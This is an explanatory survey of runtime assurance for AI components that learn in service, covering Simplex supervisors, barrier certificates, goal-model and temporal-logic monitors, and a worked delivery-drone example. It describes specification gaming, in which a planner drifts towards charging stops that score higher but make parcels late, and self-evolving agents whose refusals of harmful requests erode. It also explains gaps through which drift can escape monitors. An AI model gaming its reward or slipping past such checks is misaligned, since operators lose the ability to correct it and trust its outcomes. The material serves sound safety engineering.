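# Monitoring and predicting the goals of AI components that change during operation

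## What is supervised, and what counts as drift

Runtime assurance is the practice of keeping a system safe in operation by monitoring a part that nobody has proven safe and overriding it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft and fighter aircraft. This is harder when the unproven part is an AI component that keeps changing after deployment. Engineers approve the component based on how it behaved before deployment, and a month later that evidence may no longer describe it. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, points out that safety assurance presumes engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. Predicting an adaptive system's performance requires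 knowing its learning history.

### Four parts and one cycle

The component is the AI part under supervision. A monitor observes it during operation and reports on its condition. A decision rule uses that report to choose whether the component or the fallback, a simpler behaviour with a proven record, has control. The monitor and the decision rule together make up the supervisor. Passing control to the fallback is a handover, and returning it to the component is a handback.

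The names for the two controllers differ between fields. Hobbs and colleagues call them primary and backup. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, call them advanced and safe, following the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified controller with a verified one. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within that design's envelope.

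In SOTER, the decision module samples the state of the robot and its surroundings at a fixed interval, Δ, and checks whether the robot could break its safety requirement within the next Δ. If it could, the module hands control to the safe controller, which steers the robot into a more conservative region. The module hands control back only once the robot is in that region.

Sensors can measure position, speed and battery charge, which a safety requirement keeps within limits, but no sensor measures a goal, so anyone supervising goals must first define what would count as evidence. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and ask what could happen during operation to defeat each claim in it. The designers then specify a monitor, a criterion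 and a trigger for each piece of such counter-evidence. For example, the monitor for a self-driving car's object detector counts missed detections across the whole fleet, and the criterion is the number of them in a set period. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, adds a deadline for the response, because an alarm is useless once it is too late to intervene safely, and an authority responsible for resolving the event.

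### The delivery drone

In a hypothetical delivery drone, for example, the component is the route planner, which keeps learning from every flight. The operator accepted it for three objectives: reach the named depot by the deadline, stay out of a no-fly zone, and land with at least 20% of the battery left. The monitor reads position, charge, planned route and time remaining. The fallback is a fixed planner restricted to surveyed routes and approved landing sites.

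The fault lies in the learning signal, the score from which the planner learns. Suppose the signal gives 10 points for an on-time delivery and, to protect the battery reserve, one point for every 5% of charge above 20% at landing. A direct flight arrives on time with 30% charge and scores 10 + 2 = 12. A drone that stops at a charging pad near the depot lands with 90%. If the deadline is loose, the parcel still arrives on time and the flight scores 10 + 14 = 24. If the deadline is tight, the parcel arrives late, but the flight still scores 14, two points more than the direct one. The planner learns in small steps, first adopting the stop on easy trips, where no one objects to it, and later extending it to urgent ones.

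Throughout this time the drone never enters the no-fly zone, and its battery looks healthier every week. Desai and colleagues built a surveillance drone that gives up its mission and lands safely when its charge runs low, but such a rule would never trigger here.

### How behaviour changes in service

Many components that use machine learning do not change in use. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) calls machine learning "trained" if it gets its weights in a learning phase and "evolving" if it alters its computation at runtime, in which case nobody can know its behaviour at design time. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish fully adaptive systems, which adjust themselves continuously, from partially adaptive ones, which do so only periodically. They do not count look-up tables as adaptive. A flight controller that selects stored parameters by airspeed behaves differently at different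 speeds, but engineers worked out each response in advance.

Continued learning alters the component's parameters, as in the drone. Memory and context can change behaviour without changing the parameters, which matters most for language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) writes the changeable state of such an agent at step t as Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ), where Θₜ is the model parameters, Mₜ is memory and context, Tₜ is tools and skills, and Wₜ is workflow. Experience from a task yields candidate updates to this state. A selection step chooses an update based on apparent usefulness and any authorisation the designers require, and this produces Aₜ₊₁. The paper calls an agent "stateful" if it only preserves its session history, and "self-evolving" only if it rewrites its own reusable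 state while it runs.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a case much like the drone's, where a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback begins to offer refunds that nobody requested. They also let a coding agent distil strategies from its own past work for three rounds. Its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although the underlying model's parameters had not changed. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents that hold to their goal under pressure often adopt the drift of weaker agents whose records are placed in their context.

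People make software and model updates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists fine-tuning, new firmware, recalibrated sensors and different payloads among the changes after which an earlier safety claim may no longer hold. An update happens at a known time, and the operator can test the new version before it flies. Continued learning spreads the same amount of change over thousands of small steps, so there is no obvious point at which to test.

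A change in the environment can also make a component perform worse, even if the component itself is unchanged. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy treat this separately from changes to the system. In their car example, modifying the vehicle calls into question the claim that the test platform resembled the real one, while operating conditions that differ from the designers' predictions call the safety case into question even if the car is unchanged. For the drone, a new tower on a familiar route would be a change in the environment.

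### Written objective, pursued goal, observed behaviour

People use "goal" to mean several things, which are distinct in the drone example. The accepted objectives are a text that the operator approved. The learning signal is a formula meant to represent that text, though it does so badly here. The observed behaviour is a record of routes, speeds and landings. Anyone with access can inspect these three directly. The pursued goal, by contrast, is a hypothesis about what best explains and predicts the planner's choices.

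*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes such a hypothesis precise without assuming that the system has desires or represents a goal internally. It counts behaviour in a setting as consistent with a goal if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there. The same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. On a trip with a loose deadline, a stop at the pad fits both "deliver on time with a good reserve" and "get to the charger". A single urgent trip might distinguish these goals even if a thousand trips with loose deadlines do not. How much a supervisor learns about goals therefore depends less on how much behaviour it records than on whether the candidate goals call for different behaviour in the situations recorded. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) takes the same behavioural view of language-model agents and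 measures drift against a baseline run without competing pressures.

Goal drift is a lasting departure of the component's pursued goal from its accepted objectives, whatever the cause. The drone's designers wrote a flawed learning signal, and exploiting such a flaw is called specification gaming. Shah and colleagues show that a learned system can also adopt an unintended goal when the feedback was correct throughout.

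The word "lasting" makes the definition hard to apply, as their Tree Gridworld experiment shows. In it, a simulated agent learns continually while earning reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. As the agent became more skilful, it cleared the trees in most of its simulated worlds, went through a long period of almost no reward, and only then learned to cut sparingly. Further learning corrected the departure in that case, but when the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and no later learning could bring them back. How long a supervisor can wait to see whether a departure passes therefore depends on how much of the damage is reversible.

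### Incompetence, concept drift and welcome change

A component may also fail because it can no longer do the task. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took the wrong order, it still steered past obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. They therefore say that a system's goal has misgeneralised only when the system retains the capabilities that the intended task needs.

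The remedy depends on which failure has occurred. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that a better world model helps a planner that predicts poorly, but makes a planner with a biased objective more effective at the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that competently pursuing a wrong goal may be the more dangerous failure, since the agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the two are often hard to tell apart, because a wrong goal frequently shows up as failure at the task. For example, a late parcel looks the same in the delivery log whether the planner misjudged the wind or went to charge.

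Concept drift, a term from the study of data streams, describes a change in the world. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines it as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs X and correct outputs y, so that Pₜ(X, y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(X, y). This section uses the term in a narrower sense, for a change in P(y | X), the right answer for a given input. A change in P(X) alone, called virtual drift or covariate shift, means only that different inputs arrive. Suppose the drone's planner receives no temperature reading. In winter the battery delivers less energy, so the same order, map and charge indication require a different route. If the planner keeps choosing routes as it did in summer, the drone may land with less than 20% charge, even though the planner is still aiming for the depot. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual and incremental drift, and a recurrent form in which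 an old pattern returns, as winter does.

A detector that looks only at incoming data can miss goal drift completely, because the mix of orders and weather may stay constant while the preference for the pad grows. The closest concept in that literature is criterion drift, which *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) attributes to the algorithm's own choices rather than to changes in the data.

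Components are allowed to learn so that some of their behaviour can change. The drone may discover that a headwind builds over the river every afternoon and take a longer path that uses less charge. This changes its routes but not its objectives. If a supervisor took control away because of this, it would commit a false handover, meaning one triggered while the component was still pursuing its accepted objectives. But a change is not acceptable just because it is useful. Chen and colleagues warn that local success is evidence that an update works, not permission to reuse it more widely. The pad stop was also useful by the drone's score. The river detour is acceptable because it meets the deadline, avoids the no-fly zone and preserves the battery reserve, on urgent trips as well as easy ones.

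Writers on language-model agents use "drift" more loosely. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), behavioural drift begins when an agent loses track of its initial goal. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) separates goal drift from the decay of skills and from the gradual distortion of stored knowledge by repeated summaries. *Agent Drift* (2026) applies "behavioral drift" to any novel strategy, such as keeping intermediate results in the chat history instead of the proper memory tool, even though the agent's goal may not have changed. Its categories are based on 342 projected cases, so they provide terms for kinds of drift but little evidence of how often each occurs in deployed agents.

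### Five positions and three questions

Engineers and researchers disagree about what a supervisor should watch. Some would limit the component's behaviour without monitoring its goal, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that this kind of protection doesn't need to be verified again when the component changes. Others would check the written objectives during operation, using either a goal model (a hierarchy of checkable sub-goals) or temporal logic (a formal language for the order and timing of events), as *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) does with the latter. Goal recognition infers the goal a component is pursuing from its actions. Another approach looks for the goal in the internal activity of the component's network. An operator can also control the changes themselves, letting an update take effect only after a check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied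 Intelligence* calls for an impact analysis of every safety-relevant change, including online adaptation.

Three questions divide these positions. One is whether anyone can catch drift in time. Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of drift and the alarm. The drone drifts in steps too small to stand out on any single flight. A predictive monitor, which estimates the chance of a future violation, might shorten the delay. Advocates of behaviour limits can tolerate a long delay if the boundary holds, but a boundary on airspace and battery does not prevent late parcels. Checked updates could stop the planner's new habit before it takes effect, but they don't protect against a tower built last week.

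Another question is when to hand control to the fallback. Switching too early grounds a drone that was only avoiding a headwind, but if the switch comes too late, the system may already have left the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

A trustworthy fallback may not always exist. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load. The drone can land at an approved site if it has enough charge, but a language-model agent halfway through moving a company's customer records has no equally obvious place to stop.

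## Limiting behaviour without knowing the goal

A supervisor can keep a system safe without information about its component's goal. It needs a definition of the forbidden states, the system's current state, and a way to check whether the fallback could still keep the system out of those states after the component's next action. If the fallback could not, the supervisor switches to it before the component takes that action. The check does not depend on the component's goal, so the same supervisor still works after the component has learned for a year.

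Fighter aircraft already have this kind of protection. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the unverified controller was a pilot who had stopped pursuing any goal. The system only had to predict the impact and have a manoeuvre ready, so it could work without diagnosing what was wrong with him.

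### Sha's argument for a simple backup

Lui Sha (2001) made the general case for such designs in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. In designs based on this belief, several teams each write their own version of a program and the system takes a majority vote, in the hope that the teams won't all make the same mistake.

The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, starts from three postulates. Complex software is harder to make reliable than simple software. The first bugs are easy to find and the last few very hard. Every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first two is

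R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that the program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Because the budget is finite, three versions get a third of the effort each.

Suppose kCt/E is 0.1 when one version gets the entire budget, which makes that version 90.5% reliable. With a third of the budget, each of three versions is 74.1% reliable, and the chance that at least two of them work is only 83.3%. The slides conclude that diversity is not the better choice, but the formula supports this only when a single version would be less than about 96% reliable. Above that, voting is more reliable. For example, where one version reaches 99.0%, three versions that split the same budget reach 99.7%. The 99.7% figure assumes that the versions fail independently, which is doubtful if all three teams worked from the same flawed specification.

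Sha's alternative is a simpler backup that handles only the critical requirements. If the backup has a tenth of the complexity and gets half the budget, it is 98.0% reliable in the first case and 99.8% in the second, better than voting in both. The comparison covers only the critical requirements and assumes that the system switches to the backup when it should.

The slides illustrate the idea with a student who must write a sorting program. He is sure he can write bubble sort, which is slow, and has a 50% chance of getting the faster quicksort right. A fast and correct program earns an A, a slow and correct one a B, and an incorrect one fails. His best plan is to run quicksort, catch any failure and fall back on bubble sort. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it, and a badly sorted list can be sorted again. In a physical system, the check has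 to come before the failure, because a drone that has flown into a wall cannot try again.

### The Simplex architecture

Crenshaw's doctoral dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, describes one cycle of the Simplex architecture. Sensors measure the system and part of its surroundings. The software estimates the current state from the readings, and each of the two controllers calculates a command from that estimate. A decision module then sends one of the commands to the actuators and records which one it chose, because the next estimate depends on the command the system has just received.

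Crenshaw's example is a remote-controlled car on a track with walls. The estimate of the car's position must be accurate to 0.25 m. The simple controller must keep the car at least 0.5 m from the wall. The complex controller may drive only while the car is at least 0.75 m from the wall, which leaves the simple controller room to act. A car 3 m from the wall and heading for it at 3 m/s is not touching anything yet, but will hit the wall in one second.

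One early prototype, which balanced a rod on a moving cart, was built to let developers load new, untested controllers while the cart was running. The decision module let the new controller act as long as the rod's angle and the cart's position stayed inside a narrow envelope, and otherwise used the simple controller, which had a wider envelope. Replacing the whole controller is a more abrupt change than a learning component is likely to make in one step, and the protection did not require anyone to understand the new code.

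The recoverable set contains the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe, and it is smaller than the set of states that currently break no rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. They also stress that the size and shape of the recoverable set depend on the controller. A simple controller that brakes harder can recover from more states, which gives the complex controller more freedom. The largest possible recoverable set, called the viability kernel, contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe within the limits of its actuators.

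### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The recoverable set usually contains infinitely many states, so engineers cannot test them one by one. They instead look for a function that separates recoverable states from the rest.

MIT's *Underactuated Robotics* explains that a Lyapunov function generalises the idea of energy. It is a positive function V of the state that decreases as the system evolves. If V can only fall while the simple controller is running, a system that starts with V below some value c will stay below c. Engineers choose c so that every state with V below c is within the safety limits, which makes all those states recoverable. The balancing rod's envelopes came from this kind of calculation.

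This asks for more than safety requires, because a falling V means that the system is settling down, whereas a safe system only has to avoid certain states. A barrier certificate drops the extra demand. Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies

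dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

while the simple controller is in charge. Here σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. When h reaches zero, the inequality leaves it no way to fall further, so a system that starts with h above zero never gets to an unsafe state. Damare and colleagues begin with a region from a Lyapunov function and expand it step by step into a larger one that only a barrier certificate can describe.

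Neither function is easy to find for a complicated controller. Adhikary and Dey (2026) make this point about Lyapunov functions for controllers that learn. The difficulty is a reason to keep the fallback simple in a Simplex design, where the proof requires such a function only for the fallback. If the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a suitable fallback and switching rule with a standard method. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which they regard as an obstacle to wider use.

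### The drone at the edge of the no-fly zone

The delivery drone is flying straight towards the no-fly zone at 10 m/s, and its fallback can brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking, which gives 100/10 = 10 m. If d is the distance to the boundary, the function

h = d − v²/(2b)

acts as a barrier. It is positive when the drone has more room than it needs to stop. During full braking the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and cannot drop below zero.

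The supervisor has to take over when the distance is less than 13.3 m, rather than 10 m, because it checks only every 0.2 s and the planner may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² between checks. In the worst case the drone covers 10 × 0.2 + ½ × 3 × 0.2² = 2.06 m before the next check and is then flying at 10.6 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 10.6²/10 = 11.24 m, which brings the total to 13.3 m.

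At 13.4 m the planner can stay in control, because even if it did the worst it could for the next 0.2 s, the fallback would stop the drone about 10 cm short of the boundary. A supervisor that intervened only at 10 m would leave the planner in control at 11 m, and by the next check the drone could be 8.9 m from the boundary and need 11.2 m to stop. Checking twice as often would reduce the minimum distance for leaving the planner in control from 13.3 m to 11.6 m, giving it more of the airspace.

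The calculation assumes the worst the planner could do in 0.2 s and checks whether the fallback could still recover, so it does not require a forecast of what the planner will do. The figure of 3 m/s² must therefore be a limit of the motors, or one that separate software enforces. If it were only the highest acceleration seen in testing, the planner could exceed it after further learning.

The supervisor can check the battery in the same way. Suppose the drone uses 2% of its charge per kilometre and the nearest approved landing site is 4 km away. To land with 20% left, it needs 28% now. If the planner proposes to fly half a kilometre further from the site, the drone would travel 5 km in total, including the return to the site, and use 10% of its charge. The supervisor should refuse unless the drone has at least 30%.

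### Barrier-based Simplex

For a drone flying in a straight line, the test needs only a stopping distance. Damare and colleagues automate the test for systems without such a simple formula. Their rule must trigger a switch if the component's command could lead to an unsafe state during the next control period or an unrecoverable state at the end of it. If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it safe indefinitely, because every period ends in a recoverable state.

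The supervisor applies the rule by estimating what h will be one period later, using a Taylor series (an approximation built from the function's present value and its rates of change). It subtracts the largest error the approximation could have and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches when the system is so close to the edge of its operating range that the error bound might not hold. The supervisor must do this hundreds of times a second, and evaluating a polynomial takes much less computation than finding every state the system could reach.

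Their case study was a detailed simulation of a microgrid, a small electrical network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, and the fallback was a conventional voltage controller. To test whether the rule switched too early, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the supervisor switched at 0.4921 kV on average, about three control periods (roughly 9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have passed the 0.4944 kV limit.

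The properly trained network settled the voltage in 84.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 115.7 for the fallback, and never triggered a switch in those 100 runs. The experimenters then searched 100,000 starting states for ones in which a small disturbance would make the network choose a dangerous command, and found five. All five led to violations when the network ran alone, but none did under supervision.

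Of these tests, the one with a controller that kept raising the voltage is the most informative for a component whose goal may drift. The controller drove the system towards the limit as steadily as any component with a drifted goal could, and the supervisor stopped it without any information about why it was doing so. However, the test was a simulation with a known mathematical model, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and other uncertainty in the system's behaviour to future work. They also considered only runs in which the battery did not switch between charging and discharging, because switching would change the equations.

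### Black-Box Simplex

Both designs so far need a fallback that engineers have proven safe in advance. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex architecture removes this requirement by checking a complete sequence of commands at every step. The component proposes the first command, and the fallback adds further commands that should bring the system to a state where it can remain safe. The decision module then simulates the sequence. If the system would stay within its limits throughout, and would continue to do so if the last command were repeated for ever, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise it discards the proposed command and carries out the next command of the last sequence that passed.

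For the drone, a sequence might be the planner's next leg followed by a flight to the nearest landing site. If the planner proposes a leg that would leave no landing site within reach, the drone follows the plan it stored earlier. It does the same if the fallback proposes a bad route or the simulation does not finish in time.

The drone provably has a safe plan at every step, because it begins with one and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. The proof requires the decision module to be correct, but neither controller has to be. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a module could reject every proposal. They therefore also prove transparency, which means that the component keeps control throughout if its commands always leave an escape, the fallback always finds it, and the decision module always accepts it.

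In the first case study, simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. With seven robots, the fallback produced an unsafe plan at the eleventh step, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve, the decision module rejected ten proposals. All twelve robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The second study used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system, which had been analysed mostly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with the minimum separation set to 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft,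 the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex allowed 1,600 feet, so it disturbed the intended routes much less. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft also began to circle roughly like traffic on a roundabout, although they had not been programmed to do so.

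A margin of half a foot is convincing in a simulation, where the decision module can predict the flight almost exactly, but real aircraft meet gusts and respond a little differently from their models. Mehmood and colleagues say that the method needs an accurate model, as does conventional control theory. For uncertain systems, the module has to compute all the states that could follow a command instead of a single path. In the study with seven robots, this took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. Mehmood and colleagues do not report the same calculation for the fifteen aircraft, whose state has 240 variables.

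Black-Box Simplex still requires a proof, but of the decision module and its model of the world rather than of the fallback. This suits a component that keeps changing, because the physics being modelled changes less than software does. Designers must still know what counts as lasting safety. A drone can land and a car can pull over, but fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a fast-moving group of them fly in separate circles, which gives a person time to intervene.

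### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation has begun to turn these ideas into requirements. ASTM F3269-21 is an industry standard for using runtime assurance to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA report meant to inform regulators, gives preliminary, non-binding recommendations and compares them with the standard.

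They ask that the monitor be as independent of the component as possible and keep working in conditions that make the component fail. If the drone's planner and monitor relied on the same satellite receiver, a false position could send the drone into the no-fly zone and also prevent the monitor from detecting the violation. The monitor must also confirm that its inputs are valid, work in all foreseeable operating conditions, and detect an impending violation early enough for the fallback to act. ASTM F3269-21 similarly requires assured data for the safety monitor.

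The backup must be correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it. It must also cover all foreseeable operating conditions and keep working through whatever disables the component. The standard requires the backup's output to be available when it is selected, and allows exactly one source to command the aircraft at any time.

The two documents differ on how much checking the component itself needs. ASTM F3269-21 advocates runtime assurance for functions that have not undergone the traditional development checks. Brat and Pai do not accept supervision as a reason to relax those checks, because safety has to be shown for the whole system and a well-built component is an additional defence. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the standard also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design. Hobbs and colleagues similarly expect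 some confidence in the primary controller.

The stricter position is difficult to meet for a learning component, because its developers can check only the version they deliver, which may have changed six months later. The more the component changes, the more the safety case has to depend on the monitor and the backup.

### Safe flights without deliveries

The case for limiting behaviour is strongest where the component is least predictable. If the drone's planner acquired a new goal, or somebody replaced its software, the 13.3 m figure would still be correct, because the proof covers every command the planner could give.

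A supervisor that limits behaviour can ignore the planner's goal, but it has to keep checking its own assumptions about the drone and the airspace. If wear reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the distance it needs to stop rises from 13.3 m to 16.1 m, and a supervisor that still assumes 5 m/s² would let it cross the boundary. The authorities might also declare a new no-fly zone around a drone already in flight, which could then be in an unrecoverable state through no action of its own.

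The list of limits is another weak point. Crenshaw observes that a system withstands only the faults its developers anticipated and can protect only properties it can monitor. If nobody thought to keep the drone away from a school playground, no limit would stop it from flying over. A clumsy planner might do so occasionally, but one that has come to prefer a charging pad beside the school would do so on every flight.

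The most direct objection is that the drone can respect every limit and never deliver a parcel. The planner's charging habit breaks no limit, and under the transparency theorem the supervisor shouldn't intervene, because after every command the drone can still stay within the limits.

Defenders of the approach reply that safety and mission success are separate claims that need separate evidence. Hobbs and colleagues present this separation as the central idea of runtime assurance. It keeps the safety proof small, because the proof doesn't have to cover what the component is supposed to achieve. Brat and Pai likewise restrict their recommendations to safety-critical runtime assurance and leave out the mission-critical kind, which concerns how well the system does its job. On this view, the operator should use delivery statistics to catch the late parcels rather than complicate a collision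 monitor.

The reply is sound for a drone that carries shoes, because a late delivery does little harm and the operator can retrain the planner next week. It is much weaker for a drone that carries blood to a hospital, where failing to deliver is itself dangerous. The separation depends on being able to sort the accepted objectives into those that protect people and those that only serve the customer. Crenshaw makes a related point about design, calling Simplex useless for any problem whose functions do not divide into a minimal set and a desired set.

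The operator could add the deadline to the limits. Suppose the fixed fallback planner needs 12 minutes to reach the hospital from the drone's current position, and the blood is due in 15. The supervisor could let the planner continue as long as the time remaining exceeds the time the fallback would need, plus a margin. While the drone sat on the charging pad, the time remaining would shrink, and the fallback would take over early enough to deliver the blood on time. The supervisor could do this without any information about the pad or why the drone had stopped there.

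However, the fallback now has to complete the mission in whatever wind and traffic it meets, when before it only had to land. By Sha's formula, the added complexity makes it less reliable for the same effort. The deadline must also be in a form the supervisor can check during the flight. This is straightforward for a time of arrival, but many accepted objectives are harder to express as a limit on the state of a machine.

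## Checking written objectives during operation

To supervise deliveries as well as safety, the operator can write the accepted objectives in a form that software can check throughout every flight. The monitor still doesn't need to infer the planner's goals, because it only compares what the drone has done with what the operator approved. A written objective can also refer to earlier and later events, as in "deliver before charging", which a limit on the drone's current position or battery level can't do.

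### Goal models

An objective such as "deliver parcels acceptably" is too vague to monitor, so a goal model breaks it into parts that software can check. In KAOS, an established method for building these models, engineers split a goal into sub-goals, where either all of them must hold (an AND refinement) or one is enough (an OR refinement). They keep splitting until each goal at the bottom of the tree is a requirement that one part of the system is responsible for. They also add obstacles, which are events that could defeat a goal, and give each obstacle a further goal that describes how the system should respond.

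The drone's top goal would have the three accepted objectives as sub-goals, joined by AND. A strong headwind would be an obstacle to arriving on time, and the response might be to warn the depot.

To evaluate the tree during a flight, engineers attach a utility function to each goal, which is a formula that turns measurements into a number between 0 (not met) and 1 (fully met). Under one common convention, an AND goal takes the lowest score among its sub-goals and an OR goal takes the highest.

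Taking the lowest score corrects the flaw in the planner's learning signal, which lets spare charge outweigh a late delivery. In the goal model, a late flight with plenty of charge scores 1 for its battery but 0 for its deadline, so it scores 0 overall. A supervisor that checked flights against this model would flag the first late parcel, but not the earlier stops on easy trips, where the drone met all three objectives.

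### MoDALAS and the behaviour oracle

MoDALAS, a framework for supervising systems with learned components, evaluates a KAOS goal model while the system runs. Some of its goals depend on how well a neural network is working, which is hard to measure from outside. For example, an object detector gives the same output when it misses a pedestrian as when the road is empty. MoDALAS therefore pairs each learned component with a behaviour oracle, a second neural network that receives the same input and predicts how well the component will perform on it.

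They demonstrated the framework on a 1.1 m long rover meant to patrol a construction site. Its camera-based detector had learned mostly from clear-weather images. They built the oracle with a tool named Enlil, which added simulated rain, dust and lens flare to images and searched for conditions that affected the detector in different ways. For each condition, Enlil measured the fall in recall, the share of objects present that the detector finds. The designers classed a fall of less than 5% as having little impact, 5 to 10% as degraded performance, and a larger fall as compromised. The oracle learned to predict the category from the camera image.

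In the rover's goal model, degraded and compromised performance are obstacles. The rover responds to degraded performance by driving more slowly and keeping further away from objects, and to compromised performance by stopping. The software combines all the utility functions into one logical expression and re-evaluates it whenever the rover's state changes. If the expression is false, the software picks and carries out a stored tactic that matches the failure.

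In the first of three scenarios, a lorry raises a cloud of dust as the rover approaches a worker. The oracle predicts that detection will degrade, and the supervisor lowers the rover's top speed and makes it pass objects at a greater distance until the dust settles. In the second, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the camera, and the rover halts until the flare disappears.

In the third scenario, the original model required exactly 2 newtons from a friction sensor and a tyre pressure of exactly 221 kPa. Small deviations scored 0 on both goals, which would have triggered the response to brake failure. The designers rewrote the goals in RELAX, a requirements language that allows partial satisfaction. The friction score now fell gradually to 0 at 1.5 newtons, and the pressure score to 0 at 14 kPa above or below the target. The same deviations then scored 0.799 and 0.95, both above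 the threshold of 0.5, so the rover continued operating.

Tolerances of this kind prevent needless interruptions, but they also let a component drift to some extent without being detected. If the drone's operator relaxed the deadline so that the score fell to 0 at ten minutes late, a planner that was four minutes late on every trip would score 0.6 each time and never trigger an alarm.

The scenarios show that the parts of MoDALAS work together, but they do not measure how often the oracle misses a problem or reports one that isn't there. The more serious limitation for goal drift is that the oracle predicts when the detector will do its task badly. Dust makes the detector worse at the task it was given, whereas the drone's planner is getting better at the wrong task. The oracle also describes the version of the detector that Enlil tested, so if the detector kept learning, engineers would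 have to rebuild the oracle regularly to keep its predictions relevant.

### The drone's objectives in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state requirements about the order of events. It starts from propositions, statements that are either true or false at each step, such as "the drone is in the no-fly zone". The usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "implies") combine them, and four further operators deal with time:

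- □p means that p is true now and at every later step.
- ◇p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- ○p means that p is true at the next step.
- p U q means that q becomes true at some point and p holds until then.

The operator can write the drone's objectives as formulas: never enter the no-fly zone (□¬zone), have at least 20% charge left whenever it has landed (□(landed → reserve)), and eventually deliver the parcel (◇delivered). An operator who already knew about the charging habit could also forbid charging before delivery by adding ¬charging U delivered.

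A monitor can check such formulas by progression. At each step, it uses the current facts to rewrite the formula into what the rest of the flight must still satisfy. A plain proposition becomes True or False. The formula ○p becomes p, because the next step is about to arrive. The formula □p becomes "whatever p requires from now on, and □p", while ◇p becomes "whatever p requires from now on, or ◇p".

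Suppose the drone must pick up a parcel and later deliver it. The requirement is ◇(p ∧ ○◇d), where p means picking up and d means delivering.

| Step | What the drone does | What remains to be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flies to the warehouse | ◇(p ∧ ○◇d) |
| 2 | Picks up the parcel | ◇d |
| 3 | Flies towards the depot | ◇d |
| 4 | Stops at the charging pad | ◇d |
| 5 | Delivers the parcel | True |

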